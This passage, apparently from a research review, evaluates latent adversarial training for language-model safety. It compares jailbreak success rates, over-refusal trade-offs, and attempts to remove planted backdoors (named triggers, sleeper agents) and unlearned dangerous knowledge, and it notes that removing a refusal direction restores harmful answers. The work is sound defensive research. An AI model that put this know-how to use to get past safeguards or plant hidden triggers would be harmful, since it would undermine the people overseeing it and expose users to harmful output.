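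Casper and colleagues ran the first two comparisons, neither of which involved jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the third, which is the best evidence that disturbing hidden layers adds protection against jailbreaks. None of the four comparisons isolates the effect of the number of hidden layers disturbed, so the case for disturbing four layers rests on Sheshadri and colleagues' trial and error.

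In the fourth comparison, *MIXAT* retrained CAT and LAT with public code. On both models below, LAT resisted PAIR better than CAT did but resisted GCG less well. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded on 37.5% of requests against LAT and 70% against CAT, while GCG succeeded on 17.5% and 7.5%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rates were 42.5% and 72.5% for PAIR, and 27.5% and 5% for GCG.

One might expect this if deeper layers represent meaning more abstractly, since PAIR changes the wording of a request but largely keeps its meaning. But the pattern didn't hold on Zephyr, where LAT with a KL penalty did worse than CAT against both attacks. The methods also use different losses, and CAT trained for 760 steps compared with LAT's 100, so depth is only one possible explanation.

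### What the bound measures

In the embedding layer, the average size of a model's token embeddings gives a rough scale for the bound, and Xhonneux and colleagues set the bound relative to it. If their figure of 0.05 for Llama 2 is a fraction of that average, the adversary can move each embedding by up to 5% of it.

The same bound on a disturbance can have different effects at different layers. The vectors in the residual stream usually grow longer from layer to layer. Each block also rescales its input before using it, so the effect of a disturbance depends on its size relative to the vector. If a typical vector were 10 units long at layer 8 and 50 at layer 30, a bound of 2 would allow a change of 20% at layer 8 but only 4% at layer 30. The effect also depends on direction, so a small push toward compliance can matter more than a large one in an irrelevant direction.

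Developers therefore choose the bound by trial and error, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in all their experiments. If the bound is too small, the adversary can't make the model comply, so the loss stays low and the training adds little to ordinary refusal training. If it is too large, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests too, as in the two-dimensional example.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying $\beta$ and the bound $\epsilon$. They measured robustness by GCG's loss, which stays high when the attack is failing. As they varied the bound, the loss ranged from about 14.9 to nearly zero. The most robust of these models scored zero on MMLU, while the least robust scored about 39%, the same as the original model. The paper's main text associates larger bounds with more robustness and less usefulness, as one would expect, but its appendix describes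 the reverse.

Testing every candidate bound with GCG is slow. A model's loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under GCG, so a developer might use the faster embedding attacks for tuning. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four data points, all from versions of one small model.

The number of search steps also limits the disturbance. For Llama 2, the step size was 0.0001 and each embedding has 4,096 numbers. If each number moved in the same direction on all ten steps, it would change by 0.001, and the disturbance would have length $0.001 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.064$. Assuming the step size and the bound of 0.05 use the same scale, the bound would shorten it by only about a fifth. If some steps cancelled out, the disturbance might never reach the bound.

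A developer could drop the bound on the disturbance's length and limit only the number of steps the adversary takes. This would avoid having to choose a separate length for each layer. The developer would still need to tune the step size, because it and the number of steps together determine how far the adversary can go.

The strength of the disturbance needs some limit. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings of their trained models without one, they broke every model. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the training hadn't merely hidden the gradients an attacker would follow.

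### Keeping the model usable

CAT relies on harmless conversations to preserve the model's abilities, and it mostly succeeds on the usual benchmarks. Phi-3's MMLU score fell from 69.4% to 67.3%. But after CAT, Phi-3 answered only 65% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, such as a request for a story, down from 97.5% before training. When trained with CAPO instead, it answered 90%, even though CAPO used no harmless data.

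Multiple-choice exams can miss this problem because researchers usually run them without the chat template, so the prompts lack the format in which the model learned to refuse. With the template on, Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before adversarial training, 217 after CAT, and 308 after R2D2.

The quality of longer answers can also suffer. In Fu and Wang's tests, a judge preferred the original Mistral 7B's answers to those of an older reference model 91.0% of the time, but only 15.8% of the time after CAT. They too had mixed in harmless conversations, so including such data doesn't guarantee good answers.

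A developer can also adjust the strength after training. CAT usually leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter, which the developer can multiply by any factor. In the *MIXAT* tests on Zephyr, larger factors made attacks less successful but gradually reduced the model's general ability. With factors above 1, the model began to refuse too much. A developer can therefore choose a compromise by changing the factor, without repeating the training.

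### When other researchers retrained LAT

The *MIXAT* researchers couldn't find a released LAT version of Zephyr, so they trained two with the official code, one with the supervised loss on harmless conversations and one with the KL penalty. For Llama 3, they compared the model Sheshadri and colleagues released with their own, trained with the KL penalty. Figures are percentages, except MT-Bench, which is scored out of 100. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science. The last row is the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR), the share of requests for which at least one attack in the test suite worked.

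| Measure | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, supervised | Zephyr, KL | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, released LAT | Llama 3, retrained LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2 | 22.9 | 55.4 | 60.8 | 58.3 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.0 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 57.9 |
| MT-Bench | 61.4 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| XSTest requests answered | 98.8 | 38.4 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 63.6 | 84.4 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
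| PAIR | 97.5 | 27.5 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| At least one attack | 100.0 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 67.5 |

With the supervised loss, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to roughly what guessing would score on four-option questions. The KL penalty preserved the MMLU score and the quality of chat answers, but ARC-Easy still fell by more than 30 points. This may be partly because the penalty only compares predictions on chat conversations, which look quite different from exam questions. That difference can't fully explain the drop, since MMLU is also an exam and its score was preserved.

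The KL version was also barely protected, with at least one attack succeeding on 97.5% of requests. Any increase in robustness noticeably reduced Zephyr's usefulness, which made LAT difficult to tune. Zephyr may be a particularly hard case because it had no refusal training to build on.

On Llama 3, the released model resisted attacks better than the retrained one and kept more of its exam performance, though it refused more harmless requests and wrote slightly worse answers. The robustness gap could be partly luck. Three attacks on a single CAT model gave at-least-one rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, a wider range than the gap between the two LAT models. The 15-point difference on ARC-Easy is harder to attribute to luck, because that test involves no random attacks.

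The released model scored 2.5 points lower on MMLU than the original, exactly the drop that Sheshadri and colleagues had measured. Their evaluation therefore seems accurate on this point, but retraining with the published code did not produce an equally good model. This fits their warning that the method is sensitive to its settings. The *MIXAT* researchers also had less reason to tune LAT carefully than to tune their own method. A longer search might have found better settings, and a retraining run on Llama 3 cost only about $7.

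Test results differ even for the released model. Yu and colleagues found that it answered 98.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, but *MIXAT* reports 63.6%. The two papers may have used different subsets or ways of counting refusals, and *MIXAT* tested a compressed version of the model. Until someone reproduces the training, good results for the released model are weaker evidence that LAT would work as well on another model.

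### Changing the objective

Two papers from 2026 leave the disturbance alone and change what the training minimises. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace CAT's plain average over adversarial examples with one that gives more weight to the hardest. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda\eta + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\mathcal{L}_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

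where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$, $\eta$ limits how far the weights can move from equality, and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The limit $\eta$ has nothing to do with the size of the disturbance. Each example's weight is proportional to $e^{\mathcal{L}_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. For losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 7%, 11% and 82% if $\lambda+\kappa$ is 1, but 30%, 32% and 38% if it is 10.

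The results below are for the version that recalculates the best $\lambda$ at every step. The attack success rate is an average over direct requests, human templates, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model and method | Attack success, before → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, before → with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
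| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5 → 6.3 | 90 → 97.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

The clearest gain is on Mistral with CAPO, where attack success more than halved with little downside. Zephyr became harder to attack but refused more than half of the harmless requests. The results depend heavily on how $\lambda$ is handled. In one test on Mistral with CAPO, holding it fixed at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting.

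These tests didn't include PAIR or any other attack in which a second model rewords the request, so they provide no evidence about CAT's weakness to such attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard training examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks. The adversary still searches the same set of disturbances, and WARDEN only changes how much the model learns from each result.

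The other change is Fu and Wang's ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, as their theory suggested. It increased training time by 9% to 36%. On Vicuna, the judge's preference for the model's answers rose from 36.7% under CAT to 65.1%, but attacks became somewhat easier. On Mistral, the preference rose from 15.8% to 29.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 12.2% to 16.2%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the preference fell from 77.1% to 74.1%, while the success rate of GCQ, a suffix attack, fell from 17.8% to 6.6%. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with the preference falling from 45.7% to 29.7% and no consistent gain in robustness.

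Fu and Wang also varied the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1. Neither robustness nor answer quality followed a clear trend, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. If the penalty's strength matters so little, some of the difference between ER-CAT and CAT may come from the lower weight ER-CAT gives the adversarial loss. That would fit the results on Vicuna and Mistral, which became more useful and easier to attack.

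## Does the training remove harmful behaviour or only suppress it?

An attack success rate measures only a model's outputs, so a low rate doesn't show whether training removed whatever inside the model produces harmful answers or left it in place and made it harder to reach. If the model can still comply, a jailbreak nobody has written yet may bring the behaviour back, and anyone who can edit the weights can restore it even more easily.

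### Two ways to reach the same loss

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT helps to remove the neural circuitry (the weights and activations) that produces unwanted behaviour. Earlier research had suggested that ordinary fine-tuning changes little of what a model knows. Samyak Jain and colleagues had compared fine-tuning to modifying a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities.

Gradient descent changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the loss on the current example. If a model already refuses a request, the circuit that would produce the harmful answer has little effect on the output, so refusal training hardly changes it. A latent adversary can activate that circuit without a jailbreak, and the away loss then has a strong gradient through it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), which applies LAT to statements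 about personality, also argues that training on abstract internal representations can produce more persistent changes than training on inputs.

But activating a circuit during training doesn't guarantee that the training removes it. Suppose that under some disturbance the model scores "Sure" at 4 and "Sorry" at 1. If these are the only candidates for the first token, "Sure" has a probability of 95%. Training could lower the score for "Sure" to −2 or raise the score for "Sorry" to 7. Either change would cut the probability of "Sure" to 5% and give the same loss. Now suppose an attacker resets the score for "Sorry" to 0. The probability of "Sure" is then 12% in the first model and 98% in the second.

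### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word. Backdoors are a good test of LAT because a trainer who doesn't know the trigger cannot train on inputs that contain it. If the behaviour disappears anyway, the training must have affected it without using the trigger.

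Text-based safety training can suppress harmful behaviour without removing it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models they called sleeper agents. One of these models behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the harmful behaviour.

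Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five language models from a competition to find backdoors. Each model gave helpful answers to harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger. The researchers fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of harmless and harmful answers from Anthropic's preference data. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

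where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The quantity $h$ is the same as in CAPO, with a harmless answer in place of the refusal. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of $h$, so the adversary minimises $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. It disturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, and the model learns to prefer the harmless answer despite the disturbance.

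The competition's reward model, which gives higher scores to safer answers, judged the results. These are the average rewards for four of the models:

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
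| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped with three of these triggers, but adding LAT raised the reward much further on all four. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone strengthened the backdoor.

The researchers also repeated the training with approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. For every trigger in the table, LAT, which disturbs the model's activations, did better with no information about the trigger than DPO did with the approximation. With the digits and symbols, for example, DPO reached only −4.2.

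The triggers may still have some effect after LAT. They lower the reward by 1.1 to 3.9 points compared with prompts without them, with the largest drop for "ILoveAppleJuice". An odd string in the prompt might lower the reward for any model's answers, so a fair test would also need a model that never had the backdoor.

The trainers also knew roughly what the backdoored models' harmful outputs looked like. They didn't use those outputs, but the preference data gave the adversary similar answers to aim for. If a backdoor caused behaviour nobody had thought of, a targeted adversary would have no such answers. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, but their results support this only when the trainer can describe the hidden behaviour.

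Disabling the original trigger may not remove a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, 2026) studied image classifiers after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. They calculated a backdoor direction by subtracting the average activations for clean images from those for triggered images, much as one calculates the refusal feature. They then searched for small pixel changes that moved the activations along this direction, and found alternative triggers that worked more than 90% of the time. Small pixel changes can fool even a classifier with no backdoor, so the alignment with the backdoor direction is important evidence that these triggers worked through the same mechanism. None of the defences was LAT, but the result shows why testing the five language models with their original triggers cannot establish that the backdoors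 are gone.

### When the hidden response is unpredictable

The trojans that Casper and colleagues tested were harder to anticipate. They planted eight keywords in Llama 2 7B Chat, each triggering a different nonsensical string. They then fine-tuned the model on desirable examples without the triggers, while adversarially perturbing its embeddings or a hidden layer, or adding random noise to that layer. The adversary was untargeted, so nothing directed it toward the nonsensical strings.

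LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding disturbances did when the training examples came from Anthropic's preference data, but worse when they came from BeaverTails. The backdoors were the same in both experiments, so changing the harmless training data was enough to reverse the result. With some settings and stopping times, all three kinds of disturbance entrenched a backdoor further, as measured by the model's loss on the planted sequences. Random noise was one of the three, so the effect doesn't require an adversary.

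The results for the image classifiers were also mixed. Half of their backdoors were triggered by a coloured patch and half by a natural feature already present in some photographs. Compared with adversarial training on pixels, LAT improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more for the patches but only 1.5% more for the natural features. In the text classifier, LAT's advantage over training with embedding disturbances was 1.0%.

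These results may differ from Sheshadri and colleagues' because training can weaken a circuit only if the adversary activates it. A targeted adversary optimised to elicit harmful answers is likely to activate a circuit that produces them, whereas an untargeted one is unlikely to activate a circuit that produces one particular nonsensical string. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, training losses and ways of planting the backdoors.

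### Relearning from two examples

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on Zephyr 7B with text about potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. They used gradient ascent, which lowers the probability the model assigns to this text, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's activations for the text toward a fixed random vector. In the LAT versions of both methods, an adversary tries to restore the model's ability to predict the text during unlearning.

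To check whether the knowledge had gone, the researchers took two passages from the text the model was supposed to forget and trained it on them up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning had been done without LAT, and 59.9% when it had been done with LAT.

Two passages cannot contain the answers to hundreds of varied questions. If retraining on them still restores the scores, most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights and become accessible again. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports further evidence from models unlearned with methods related to RMU. Fine-tuning them on dangerous text from one of the two subjects also restored knowledge of the other, which the text could hardly have taught. Fine-tuning on irrelevant text did not restore it.

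The lower percentage for LAT suggests that it removed more, but the underlying scores support this less clearly. The table shows the two comparisons with the most complete figures. WMDP scores are percentages, and guessing would score 25%.

| Subject and method | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
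| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU with LAT | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

The LAT models regained at least as many points as the others, but closed a smaller share of the gap because they had started from lower scores. They still showed less knowledge after relearning, which is a practical benefit, but these figures don't show that each relearning step restored less of it. Each method had only three runs, so the differences after relearning are also uncertain.

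Resistance to relearning can be misleading evidence of removal if unlearning has damaged the whole model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B regained about 27 percentage points after RMU, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Such damage doesn't seem to explain the LAT results. Adding LAT to gradient ascent raised the score on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, from 30.2% to 32.1%, though the original model scored 39.5%. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the score by 2.1 points.

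Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to unlearn the Harry Potter books, then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts alone. When the prompt contained a summary of the series, the model's familiarity score was 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it, compared with 0.575 for the original model. A jailbreak prompt and questions in Spanish also drew out less knowledge after LAT. In a variant with low-rank adapters and rescaled disturbances, LAT made little difference, with scores of 0.130 and 0.119 for the summary. These results show better protection against several ways of asking, but testing with prompts alone can't show whether the knowledge was removed or only made inaccessible to prompts.

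### Changing the weights or the activations

A later comparison found no advantage for LAT. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for unlearning dangerous biology in Llama 3 8B, using attacks that included adversarial prompts, changes to the activations, pruning and fine-tuning to try to recover the knowledge. After the most effective attack on the weights or activations, the model scored 57% on WMDP biology with RMU alone and 64% with RMU and LAT, compared with 70% for the original model before any attack. After the most effective attack using only prompts, it scored 34% with RMU alone and 39% with RMU and LAT.

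A similar gap existed before any attack, when the LAT version scored 32% and RMU alone 26%, so LAT had already unlearned less. The results may differ from Sheshadri and colleagues' because of the different base model, the stronger attacks or the way the researchers chose which stage of training to test. Unfamiliarity with LAT is probably not the reason, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Ewart worked on both papers. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

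Unlearning is a demanding test because its purpose is to remove knowledge. A model trained to refuse might keep everything it knows about explosives and still be safe when users can only send it text, but that remaining knowledge matters when someone can download the weights.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including the released versions of Llama 3 8B trained with LAT and with ReFAT. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They measured harmfulness with StrongReject, which scores from 0 to 1 whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Some attacks fine-tuned the models on large amounts of harmful text, which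 may have taught them something new. Even so, the results are strong evidence that neither LAT nor ReFAT reliably removes the ability to give harmful answers.

### Inside a LAT-trained model

Few studies have looked directly at how LAT changes a model's internals. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with versions trained further under disturbances to the embeddings or to layer 4. The layer-4 version used Casper and colleagues' untargeted form of LAT, so the findings may not apply to the targeted form, which worked best against jailbreaks.

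They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the activations at the last token. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the variation in these differences as possible, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first two directions accounted for these shares:

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Together |
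|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding disturbance | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but concluded that it had concentrated refusal, making a single vector a better approximation. However, most of the increase in concentration came from the second direction, and the LAT model's representation is only slightly more concentrated in one direction than the original's. The harmful and harmless instructions also differed in subject and style, so some of the variation may be unrelated to refusal.

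The researchers then intervened on the models. They calculated each model's refusal feature at layer 14 and removed it throughout the network, using either the model's own feature or one from another version. These are the shares of 520 harmful requests that the models still refused:

| Model under attack | Its own feature removed | Original model's feature removed | LAT model's feature removed |
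|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding disturbance | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues say that LAT makes a model more robust to features from other models but more vulnerable to its own. When each model was tested against its own feature, the LAT model refused least often, but only its difference from the embedding version is clear. Its 3.5-point difference from the original model is within the test's uncertainty.

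When all three models were attacked with the same feature, whether from the original model or the LAT model, the LAT model refused most often. Its own feature was a more effective attack, and it worked even better on the other two models. An attacker with access to the weights could use any of these features, so a model's lowest refusal rate matters most, and the LAT model's was the highest of the three. The researchers did not try the embedding version's feature on the other models, and they trained on only one base model. They call the overall gain in robustness marginal and not definitive.

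These results are more informative about refusal than about the circuits that produce harmful answers. After LAT, refusal still depended heavily on an easily calculated direction in the model's activations, and removing it stopped the model from refusing about five requests in six. Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama 3 after targeted LAT. With the refusal direction removed, the model gave harmful answers to 45% of requests, so the training had not erased its ability to produce them.

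It is still unclear whether LAT removed the backdoors or only suppressed them. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support the removal hypothesis without confirming it, and they left analysis of the mechanisms to later work. A more direct test would be to identify the activations that produce the triggered behaviour before training, then recreate them afterwards. If the harmful answers came back, LAT would only have disconnected the trigger from a circuit that still worked. If they didn't, and neither alternative triggers nor brief retraining could restore them, the case that LAT had removed the circuit would be much stronger.

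## What happens when latent perturbations and attack texts are tested side by side?

A developer whose users can only send text may care less about what remains in a model's weights than about which jailbreak prompts work. The most useful evidence would come from training three versions of the same model, one on attack texts, one on latent perturbations and one on both, then attacking each version in the same way. *MIXAT* comes closest to this experiment, though it perturbs token embeddings rather than deeper layers.

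### Four ways to train one model

The attack texts in the experiment are the persuasive paraphrases (PAP) described earlier. Write $\mathcal{R}(x)$ for the set of paraphrases of a harmful request $x$, and $x+\delta$ for a request with the disturbance $\delta$ added to its embeddings. The four methods train on these sets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PAP-AT:} \quad & \mathcal{R}(x) \\
\text{CAT:} \quad & \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\} \\
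\text{DualAT:} \quad & \mathcal{R}(x) \,\cup\, \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\} \\
\text{MixAT:} \quad & \{x'+\delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\}
\end{aligned}
$$

PAP-AT trains on the paraphrases as they are, and CAT trains on plain requests with disturbed embeddings. DualAT alternates between the two, so each batch of harmful examples contains only one kind. MixAT, the method the researchers propose, disturbs the embeddings of paraphrases. By default, it does this in only half of its batches and starts from plain requests in the rest, as in CAT.

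The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why the starting point might matter. Attack C, at (0, 5), was too far from the harmful request at (3, 1) for a disturbance of length 2.6 to reach. Suppose one paraphrase of the request sits at (1, 4). It is also out of reach from the request, at a distance of 3.6, but it is only 1.4 away from C, so an adversary that starts from the paraphrase can reach C.

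Starting from a paraphrase also partly makes up for CAT's inability to add tokens. MixAT perturbs sequences the length of its paraphrases, which may bring its training closer to the long prompts that many jailbreaks use.

The researchers looked for signs of this wider coverage by comparing several prompts in another language model's representation space. A perturbed paraphrase was less similar to the original request than either an unperturbed paraphrase or the original request with a perturbation. However, the comparison used only one request, about the Khmer Rouge. When they perturbed another paraphrase of it, the model repeated the word "the", so the adversary doesn't always find a state in which the model complies.

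### Counting a request as broken

To compare the methods, the researchers introduced the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR). For $n$ harmful requests and a suite of attacks $A$, let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{ALO-ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a \in A}\, s_{i,a}$$

Suppose each of six attacks succeeds on 10% of requests. If they succeed on the same requests, the ALO-ASR is 10%. If they succeed independently, it is $1-0.9^6$, or about 47%, and if no two succeed on the same request, it is 60%. The average success rate is 10% in all three cases, but an attacker who can try all six attacks will succeed on six times as many requests in the last case as in the first.

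The measure has two drawbacks. It can rise but never fall as researchers add attacks to the suite, so figures from different suites aren't comparable. It also accumulates the judge's mistakes, so small differences between low scores mean little. If a judge wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successes, and its mistakes were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score about 13% on a suite of seven attacks.

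### What each ingredient adds

Zephyr 7B started with no safety training, so almost all of its resistance must come from the method being tested. The attack success rates below are percentages of 40 HarmBench requests. The CAT model is the one the researchers retrained from public code.

| Measure | Original | PAP-AT | CAT | DualAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
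| PAP | 87.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Human templates | 100.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| At least one attack | 100.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| XSTest requests answered | 98.8 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 74.0 |

PAP-AT, which trains on paraphrases, is weak against suffixes and human templates. It also answers 17.5% of direct requests, probably because its training included no examples of refusing plainly worded ones. CAT, which trains on embedding perturbations, blocks all direct requests and human templates and most suffixes, but PAIR still succeeds against it more than half the time.

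CAT's result on human templates is good evidence that disturbances can replace some attack texts. CAT trained on no templates, yet it cut their success rate from 100% to 0%. Results on two other attacks also support this. On Llama 3 8B, CAT cut the success rate of improved few-shot jailbreaking, a relative of many-shot prompting, from 94% to 0%. On Zephyr, it cut the success rate of BEAST's suffixes from 87.5% to 0%.

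Training on paraphrases helps against attacks where training on latent perturbations fails. DualAT, which trains on both separately, comes close to the better of PAP-AT and CAT on every attack. The benefit of paraphrases extends beyond persuasion attacks to PAIR and TAP, but their prompts can look much like the training paraphrases. In the examples *MIXAT* prints for one database attack, the paraphrase asks how an ethical hacker might test for a weakness, and the PAIR and TAP prompts ask the model to imagine being a security researcher. Training on paraphrases may therefore cover a broad family of fluent rewordings, but this doesn't show that the model could resist a very different style.

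MixAT improves on DualAT mainly against PAIR and TAP. Its ALO-ASR is 15.0% in the results table but 12.5% in the text, which matches the result of a test without human templates. With either figure, the difference from DualAT's 22.5% is only a few requests, so this comparison is weak evidence that perturbing the paraphrases themselves works better than alternating between the two kinds of training.

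### Varying the share of paraphrases

Much stronger evidence comes from 20 training runs on Zephyr with different proportions of paraphrases. The table gives the ALO-ASR as a percentage. With no paraphrases, both methods reduce to CAT on the same short training schedule.

| Share of batches from paraphrases | DualAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 10% | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| 20% | 72.5 | 20.0 |
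| 30% | 65.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| 60% | 27.5 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 77.5 | 12.5 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the disturbance alone. With paraphrases in every batch, DualAT becomes PAP-AT, and MixAT differs from PAP-AT only by disturbing the paraphrases' embeddings. The disturbance lowered the ALO-ASR from 77.5% to 12.5%. The success rate fell from 55% to 2.5% for GCG and from 57.5% to 10% for human templates. The two models answered about the same share of XSTest's harmless requests, 94.0% without the disturbance and 93.6% with it.

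The top two rows for MixAT show the effect of the texts alone. When paraphrases replaced plain requests in a tenth of the batches, or about 30 of 300 training steps, the ALO-ASR fell from 75% to 22.5%. The success rate of persuasive paraphrases fell from 47.5% to 12.5%, and PAIR's fell from 25% to 2.5%. A developer may therefore need to include some attack texts in training, but not many.

MixAT also did better than DualAT at eight of the nine intermediate settings, with an average ALO-ASR of about 14% compared with DualAT's 38%. This is much stronger evidence than the difference at 50% alone. Results vary a good deal between neighbouring settings, so the table doesn't show which proportion is best, and the researchers found no clear optimum either.

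A static version of MixAT, which generated all its attacks against the original model before training, had an ALO-ASR of 25% on Zephyr and 55% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 15% and 25% for the standard version. Part of MixAT's benefit therefore comes from generating attacks against the model as it changes during training, as R2D2 does.

Adding suffixes to the training texts helped too. When GCG attacks with embedding disturbances made up 10% of the training mixture, the ALO-ASR fell from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr and from 25% to 15% on Llama 3. GCG's own success rate on Llama 3 fell from 22.5% to 2.5%. This is some evidence against relying on disturbances to cover suffixes, even when the training includes other attack texts. However, training Zephyr with the suffixes cost about $80, compared with $11 without them on the same type of processor.

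### Other models, and the released LAT model

The researchers repeated the comparison on five more models but tested DualAT on only one of them, Llama 3 8B, where its ALO-ASR was 37.5%.

| Model | At least one attack: PAP-AT | CAT | MixAT | XSTest answered: PAP-AT | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 77.5 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 95.0 | 52.5 | 85.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
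| Llama 3 8B | 70.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 92.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.0 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 71.6 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
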